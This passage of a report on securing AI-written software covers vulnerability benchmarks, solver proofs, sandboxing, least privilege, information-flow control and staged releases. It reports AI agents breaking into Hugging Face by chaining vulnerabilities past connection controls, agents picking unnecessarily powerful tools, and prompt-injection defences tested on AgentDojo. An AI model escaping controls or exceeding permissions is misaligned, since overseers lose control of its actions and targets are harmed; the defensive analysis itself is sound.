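These low scores may seem inconsistent with what the leading laboratories' models did in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Claude Opus 5 found most of the open-source bugs in Yang and colleagues' review benchmark.

The results differ partly because they measure different things. A break-in shows that agents found at least one usable route, while recall is the share of all known flaws that an agent finds. An agent that found 50 of a system's 500 serious vulnerabilities would be very useful, and very dangerous in the wrong hands, but its recall would be only 10%. Defenders have more reason to care about the other 450, because an attacker may need only one of them.

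The agents also had very different resources and information. OpenAI's agents had a weekend and could test their ideas against running systems. In the localization benchmark, GPT-5.5 could run 15 commands per project, and its most expensive setting cost about 28 cents per task. In the review benchmark, the agent already knew which change to examine.

VulnGym's main comparison covered DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3, and its results don't include any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Stronger models with more time would probably score higher on both benchmarks, but it is unclear by how much.

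Neither benchmark reports faults of combination separately. A useful test would merge two changes that are each safe alone but create a fault together, then ask an agent to review the result without telling it that there is a fault. It would also include harmless merges to measure how often the agent raises a false alarm.

### Proofs that a flaw exists

A solver can sometimes determine whether a suspected flaw can occur. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) applied this approach to 3,500 programs that seven models wrote for security-sensitive prompts. Its tool, COBALT, searches for suspicious patterns and translates some of them into formulas. The solver Z3 then looks for an input that triggers the flaw.

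Suppose a C program requests 4*n* bytes of memory to store *n* whole numbers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, a result above 4,294,967,295 wraps around, starting again from zero. If *n* is 1,073,741,825, then 4*n* should be 4,294,967,300, but it wraps around to 4. The program reserves room for one number and may then write more than a billion, far past the end of the reserved memory.

COBALT reported a vulnerability in 55.8% of the programs, and Z3 found a triggering input for 1,055 of the findings. Blain and Noiseux built test programs for seven selected cases, and six showed the fault. The newer version of Python they used blocked the seventh.

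A comparison of COBALT with six common analysis tools used a smaller set of 250 programs, 90 of which had flaws confirmed by Z3. Semgrep flagged two of the 90, both because they contained an unsafe text function, and CodeQL flagged none. The paper's abstract says that the six tools combined flagged 7.6% of all the programs, but the detailed results give that figure for Semgrep and Bandit alone.

This comparison favours COBALT, because the other tools were tested on flaws that COBALT had selected. It doesn't measure how many flaws the other tools find that COBALT misses. Blain and Noiseux also founded Cobalt AI, the company behind the tool. The result is still good evidence of a gap in the other tools, since most of them can't detect that a particular multiplication can wrap around.

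The proofs also depend on assumptions about the rest of the program. COBALT lets *n* take any value. If the code that calls the function limits *n* to 1,000, the flaw can't occur. But the flaw can occur if an agent later connects the function to a public form with no limit, even though the function itself hasn't changed. The result also depends on the assumption of 32-bit arithmetic. On a 64-bit computer, C normally does this multiplication with 64-bit numbers, and the same value of *n* would not wrap around.

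Blain and Noiseux then asked models to review their own flawed code. The models recognised the vulnerability in 70 of 89 programs (78.7%), with rates from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large. But every program in the test was flawed, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. The high rate of reports on fixed projects in the localization benchmark shows why such a test should include safe code.

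Each program in the study stood alone, so neither the proofs nor the reviews show how well these methods find flaws between components.

### Proofs that a property holds

COBALT looks for an input that breaks a property, whereas formal verification aims to prove that no such input exists. A successful proof covers every input, including those that a tester or attacker has not thought of yet. A "clean" result from COBALT doesn't guarantee this, because it means only that the tool found no suspicious pattern.

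A common method is to prove that an invariant holds when the program starts and that every operation preserves it. For the permission cache, a suitable invariant is "if the cache contains a 'yes' for a user and a file, so does the database".

| Operation | Database | Cache | Does it preserve the invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | No change | Copies the database's answer if it has no entry | Yes |
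| Revoke one user | Sets the rows to "no" | Deletes the user's entries | Yes |
| Revoke in bulk | Sets the rows to "no" | No change | No |

When someone runs the verifier on the merged code, the proof fails at the bulk button, even though the button's author had never heard of the cache and neither author thought of the sequence of actions that exposes the fault. Formal verification is therefore better suited to faults of combination than any of the testing methods, provided that someone has written down the right invariant and the team repeats the proof after every merge. Proving each component separately is enough only when the components' assumptions and guarantees match, as in assume-guarantee reasoning.

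Whether a proof finds the fault depends on which property the team chooses. Suppose the team proves "after the revoke function runs for a user, the service refuses that user". The merged program satisfies this property even though Dana keeps her access, because the bulk button never runs the revoke function.

A proof can also depend on an assumption that is false in practice. The table assumes that each operation finishes before the next one starts. In a busy service, a request might read "yes" from the database just before an administrator revokes access, then store that answer in the cache just after the revoke function clears it. The cache would then contain an outdated "yes" even without the bulk button. A verifier would find this fault only if its model of the program allowed operations to overlap.

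AI models could reduce the work of writing proofs, and nobody would have to trust the model, because a separate program checks each step and rejects any proof that contains a mistake. This is an advantage over AI review, which may wrongly label code as safe.

However, the checker can't determine whether the property is the one the team needs. A model that fails to prove a property might weaken it or add an assumption, such as "nobody changes the permissions table except through the revoke function". With that assumption, a proof about the cache could succeed, but it would not apply to the program with the bulk button. Someone therefore has to read the property and its assumptions, even if nobody reads the proof. These may be only a few lines long, while the code and proof may run to thousands, but judging them requires knowing what revoking access is supposed to achieve and which other parts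 of the system can change access.

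## How to limit the damage from untested combinations

Some faulty combinations will get past every review, test and proof. A team can still limit what such a fault can reach, how long its effects last, how many systems it affects at once, and how many new combinations enter the program. Most of these measures work even if nobody has noticed the fault.

### Isolating code from the machine

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, files and network connections, and programs use system calls to get access to them. Methods of isolating code differ mainly in how much of the host machine the code can still access.

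A process sandbox runs the code as an ordinary program, but the kernel refuses certain requests (system calls), such as those to read files outside one folder. A container also uses the host's kernel but gives the code its own view of the files, the network and other running programs. Blocking more system calls makes either method safer but breaks software that needs those calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program makes 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, needs 224.

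A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel still has to get through the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. Amazon designed its version of that software, Firecracker, to be small. It has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a common alternative.

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can reach the host only through functions the host provides. Developers have to compile their code to this format, so it doesn't suit an agent that needs to run whatever tools a project already uses.

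| Method | What the code shares with the host | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and any files the rules allow | About 5 milliseconds to start |
| Container | The kernel | About 0.6 seconds to start |
| MicroVM | The hardware and the software that runs the virtual machine | About 2.4 seconds to start a container inside one |
| WebAssembly | The program that runs the WebAssembly code | Often 20% to 35% slower than ordinary compiled code |

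These figures come from different machines, and some come from people measuring their own products. Wang and Zheng (2026), who report the first figure in *Sandlock*, built the sandbox they tested. The container and microVM figures come from *Goldilocks Isolation*, by Moore and Zenla (2025), whose company sells a competing system. Agache and colleagues at Amazon report a much shorter time for Firecracker, under 125 milliseconds, but they count only until the virtual machine starts running the application, while Moore and Zenla count until a container is running inside the virtual machine.

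*Accelerating QUIC Encryption in WebAssembly Using WASM-SIMD* (2026) cites tests in which fast WebAssembly runtimes came within 20% of the speed of ordinary code on one common type of processor and within 35% on another. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) measured a 23.6% slowdown with one runtime.

Start-up time matters because an agent may run dozens of commands per task. Starting a new environment for each of 50 commands would add about a quarter of a second in total with the process sandbox, about 29 seconds with containers and about two minutes with microVMs. Using one environment for the whole task avoids most of that delay, but each command then runs with the files and settings left by earlier ones.

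OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, advises developers in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* to run coding agents in an isolated environment, but many apparently don't. In an informal survey reported in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The sample was small, and Prasakis recruited respondents mainly through personal and university networks, so the figure may not apply to developers in general.

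Isolation can fail if the kernel or the virtual-machine software has a flaw. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM over their own sandbox when hostile customers share a machine. Controls on outside connections can fail too. According to Prasakis, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face got past such controls by exploiting a chain of vulnerabilities.

Even a perfect sandbox would not prevent many of the faults that come from combining code. The permission cache and the bulk button belong to the same service, so they would run inside the same sandbox, and Dana would keep her access. The tests that deleted the sales records would also have deleted them from inside a microVM if it could connect to the live database.

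### Giving code only the permissions it needs

The sales example calls for least privilege, which limits what code may do wherever it runs. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) traces the principle to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, who also argued that programs should have no access by default. But coding agents usually start with access to all the files, passwords and network connections of the developer who launched them.

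In most operating systems, a program can request any file by name, and the system opens it if the user running the program has access. In a capability-based design, a program can use only the capabilities that another component has given it. A capability is a reference that the program can't forge and that permits specific actions on one resource. WebAssembly works similarly, since a program can't open files unless it is given a function for opening them.

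With capabilities, the sales report would receive a read-only connection to the live database, and the tests would receive full access to the test database. Copying the live address into a settings file would then give no access, because an address alone doesn't open a connection. Capabilities can also prevent the confused-deputy problem. The public chatbot would pass the reporting service a capability for one customer's records, and the service would use that instead of its own broad access.

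This design puts an upper limit on what a new combination can do. If component A holds the set of capabilities *C*(A) and component B holds *C*(B), then together they can use at most

*C*(A) ∪ *C*(B)

unless a third component gives them more. Nobody needs to have tested the pair to know this. But the union can still be dangerous, for example if A can read private data and B can send email.

Agents make it harder to choose the right permissions, because nobody knows in advance which steps they will take. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a team must set limits at several levels, including which tools an agent can see, what inputs it may give them, how much data comes back and what it may pass to a subagent. According to *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), current coding agents often apply one policy to a whole task, so two agents can't have different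 permissions. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes deriving permissions from the developer's request, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test can't also change the system that releases the software. It adds that designs that separate an agent's powers or check its actions are untested in software repositories, where ordinary documentation often contains real commands.

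Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the privileges they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

Enforcing limits from outside the model works better, but it also blocks legitimate work. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) put a separate policy check between an agent and the operating system. On a benchmark of 313 cases, the attack success rate fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the system wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. If refusals were independent at that rate, only about 31% of ten-action tasks would finish without one. Real refusals probably cluster in certain kinds of action, so many tasks might have none while others are blocked repeatedly.

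In *Bounded Agents* (2026), limits on what agents can delegate to each other lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points. That result relied on simulated human approval for some actions. A real person would take time to answer and might approve the wrong ones.

A stricter defence can block a lot of useful work while adding almost no protection. *Ajar* (2026) measured how many unnecessary actions five defences allowed, with harmful actions weighted more heavily. Two of the defences scored almost the same, but one completed 37 percentage points more ordinary tasks than the other.

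### Rules that follow the data

Giving each component few permissions doesn't control what happens to data after one component passes it to another. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two most common kinds of label, which mark data as public or secret and as trusted or untrusted. When a program combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

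label(result) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

where ⊔ means "the stricter of the two". Suppose an agent summarises a public web page that anyone could have edited together with a secret customer record. The summary is then both untrusted and secret. If the rules forbid sending secret data outside the company, the email tool refuses the summary, however many components have handled it in between. The rule also applies to components that developers add later, provided the system tracks data through them.

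A model's output may depend on anything it has read, so the safe approach is to give everything it writes the strictest label found in its input. But under this rule, an agent that has read one secret file and one web page may be unable to send any message or take any important action. Some systems reduce this problem by splitting the work between two models. One plans the task without reading untrusted text, and the other reads that text but can't take actions.

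The loss of useful work can be large. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks, such as banking, and encounter text planted to misdirect them. All runs used GPT-4o and the benchmark's built-in defence.

| Added policy | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|
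| None | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Rules about where data came from | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Full information-flow control | 33.2% | 34.4% |

With full information-flow control, the agent completed about 40% as many tasks as it did without an added policy. Planted text no longer reduced that number, but many developers would switch off a tool that fails at two thirds of its tasks. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might find more ways to finish a task within the rules.

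A better arrangement of agents can also reduce the loss. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that giving sensitive tools only to certain agents can help. Wang and Zheng's sandbox similarly lets a developer divide a task into stages with different permissions. The stage that reads untrusted text has no network access, and the stage with network access never receives that text directly. However, a hijacked early stage can still control what it passes on, and the developer has to divide the task so that each stage can still do its part.

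Labels can also be wrong. If the file-sharing service labelled each file with the users who may read it, and a component kept an old copy of a label that still listed Dana, the rules would let Dana open the file.

The experiments on permissions and information flow mostly measured attacks through planted text or harmful commands. They don't show how often these defences would limit the damage from accidental faults that arise when code is combined.

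### When the task needs the dangerous permission

Least privilege offers little protection when the permission a task needs is enough to do harm. For example, the script that deleted 3,000 customers' files because of a database fault used only the permission it was meant to have. A sandbox would have had to allow access to those files, and information-flow rules would not have stopped the script, because no secret data left the company.

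A team can sometimes narrow the permission. If the bulk button called the revoke function for each user, it wouldn't need write access to the permissions table. But this depends on finding a safer way to do the same job.

Otherwise, the team can limit how much each tool can do. If a refund tool allows at most £100 per refund and 20 refunds a day, a faulty program can lose at most £2,000 a day through it. A deletion tool could stop after ten customers and ask a person to continue. Legitimate work sometimes exceeds such limits, and after a few interruptions someone may raise them to a level that no longer offers much protection.

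Approval has a similar problem. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a company whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but someone who nearly always clicks "yes" may not carefully read the few that aren't. Jing's system at least ties each approval to the exact code that will run, so an agent can't change a script after someone has approved it.

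Delaying the effect of an action can help more. A service can hide deleted files for 30 days before erasing them, and Wang and Zheng's sandbox can hold back changes to files until someone accepts them. The sandbox can't yet hold back messages sent over the network, and a delay can't undo a leak once an outsider has read the file.

### Making access expire

A team can also limit how long a fault lasts. Entries in the permission cache last 24 hours, so the bulk button can leave a user with access for up to a day. A 60-second lifetime would reduce that maximum to a minute. If entries never expired, access could continue indefinitely.

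The minute has to start when the service reads the database. Some caches restart the timer whenever someone uses an entry, which would let Dana keep her access forever by opening the file every 50 seconds.

Expiry works even if nobody knows about the bulk button. It also covers any other code that changes the permissions table without clearing the cache, including code added later.

The price is more database reads. Suppose requests for a particular user and file arrive at random at an average rate *λ*, and each cache entry lasts for a time *T*. After each database read, the cache answers an average of *λT* requests before the entry expires. The share of requests that reach the database is therefore

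1 / (1 + *λT*)

| Lifetime of an entry | Longest access after bulk revocation | Share reaching the database at one request a second | Share reaching the database at ten requests an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 0.001% | 0.4% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 0.03% | 9% |
| 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 1.6% | 86% |

For a file that a program checks every second, the 60-second cache still avoids more than 98% of the reads. For a file that a person opens ten times an hour, it avoids only about 14%, and the team might do better to remove the cache and speed up the database.

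Credentials can expire too. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends that agents get a short-lived credential from a separate service for each operation, and OWASP gives similar advice. In the sales example, if the password had expired after an hour, the next day's deletion would have failed with a login error. But if the settings file fetched a new password automatically to keep the report working, the tests would have received it as well.

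A short lifetime doesn't help when the harm happens quickly. A program can download thousands of files in a minute, and in the tests a single command emptied the sales table.

### Releasing changes gradually

In a staged release, a team gives a new version to a small share of users, watches for problems and then gives it to more users. If 1,000 of a service's 100,000 users receive the version first, a fault that the team notices at this stage directly affects at most those 1,000, though damage to a shared database can still affect everyone.

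Rare faults may not appear in time. Suppose a fault affects one user in 10,000 each day. In a group of 1,000 users, the chance that it affects anyone on a given day is

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

and the chance over three days is about 26%. The fault would probably get through a three-day first stage without affecting anyone. A security fault can also affect users without producing an error, so the team needs a monitor that checks the relevant invariant.

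Gradual release can even create a fault, because the old and new versions run side by side. Suppose the file-sharing service has ten servers and the team installs the permission cache on one of them first. An administrator revokes a user in the ordinary way, but her request goes to one of the other nine servers, where the old revoke function updates the database but doesn't clear the cache. The first server keeps its outdated "yes", even though the bulk button doesn't exist yet. To prevent this, the team could first give every server a revoke function that clears all the caches, and only then add the cache.

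If something goes wrong, the team can return to the previous version. This restores the code, but it doesn't recover deleted records or undo a leak. The old code also has to work with any data the new version has written, and that combination may also be untested. A switch that turns off only the cache may be safer than undoing a whole release.

Separate credentials also limit how far a fault can spread. If every customer's data has its own key, a component that handles one customer can't damage another's records. OWASP advises against giving software release keys to tools that review pull requests, and against keeping production credentials in development environments. Separating credentials creates more keys to issue, replace and revoke. A service that issues them automatically reduces the work, but then every component depends on that service.

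These measures protect only the organisation that uses them. If a model has written the same flaw into hundreds of companies' code, one company's careful release does not protect the others.

### Building from reviewed modules

The last approach is to create fewer new combinations. Enyedi proposes repositories of human-certified modules. Each module would pass automated checks of its origin and dependencies, a security review by people, and trial runs in a sandbox. The repository would then publish it with a machine-readable description of the inputs it accepts, the permissions it needs and the invariants it relies on. Coding agents could choose only modules from the repository, and a tool would check that the modules' descriptions are compatible.

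For the file-sharing service, one module could contain the permissions table, the cache and the revoke function, with a rule that no other code may write to the table. A developer could still add a bulk button, but the tool would reject a version that bypassed the revoke function, provided the reviewers had written that rule down.

Reusing modules that people have already used together can remove a large part of the checking. A program with 100 components has 4,950 pairs of components. If 80 of the components are such modules, 3,160 of those pairs are familiar and 1,790 involve at least one new component. If reviewers had examined each module only by itself, all 4,950 pairs would be new. Updating a module makes its combinations new again.

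The main objection is that many programs would share any flaw in a popular module. Suppose 1,000 companies each replace their own permission code, which has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, with the same reviewed module, which has a 1% chance. The average number of flawed programs falls from 100 to 10, but there is now a 1% chance that all 1,000 are flawed at once.

Enyedi describes three cases that show how far such failures can spread:

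- Attackers put malicious code into an update of SolarWinds' Orion software, and about 18,000 organisations downloaded it. The update carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature.
- A flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, became public in 2021, and attackers were still exploiting it in 2025.
- In 2024, investigators found a hidden entry point in XZ Utils, a compression tool that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend on. The attacker had spent years earning the trust of the project's maintainer.

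Enyedi argues that review by several people and verifiable records of how each module was built would make such attacks harder. That seems likely, but a certified module would also be a more valuable target, because developers would have less reason to check it themselves. A single correction can fix every copy of a shared module, which is an advantage over shared habits in a model, but the Log4j case shows that many users may take years to install the correction.

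Nobody has tested the proposal, and Enyedi lists certifying thousands of modules as an unsolved problem. Companies that can't find enough reviewers for their own pull requests may struggle to provide them for a shared repository. The approach is probably most useful for a few security-critical tasks that many programs share, such as checking passwords and permissions.

### Who is responsible for the whole product

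A product that combines a company's own code, generated code and outside modules may be unsafe even if each contributor did an acceptable job. OWASP recommends that every AI-generated change have a human owner responsible for its security. That can still leave nobody responsible for the combination, since the cache and the bulk button could have different owners.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act places legal responsibility on the manufacturer of the whole product, meaning the company that sells software or a connected device under its own name, even if someone else wrote the code. The Act makes no exception for AI-generated code.

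The Act entered into force in December 2024 and applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty also covers products already on the market.

Most of the other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then assess the security risks of the whole product, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and design it to reduce the impact of incidents. They must also take due care that outside components, including free open-source ones, don't compromise the product's security. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they must fix it in their product and tell whoever maintains the component. They must keep a list of at least the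 main components and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The list of components could help a manufacturer find every product that contains a flawed module. It would be less useful for the permission fault, because it would include the outside packages but not the two conflicting changes.

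The Act also leaves out much of the code that agents write. It covers products that companies place on the EU market, so it generally doesn't cover a script that an agent runs inside a company. It may not cover a file-sharing service that people use only through a website either. If the company that runs the service also sells a phone app that can't work without it, the Act covers the app and the part of the service the app depends on.
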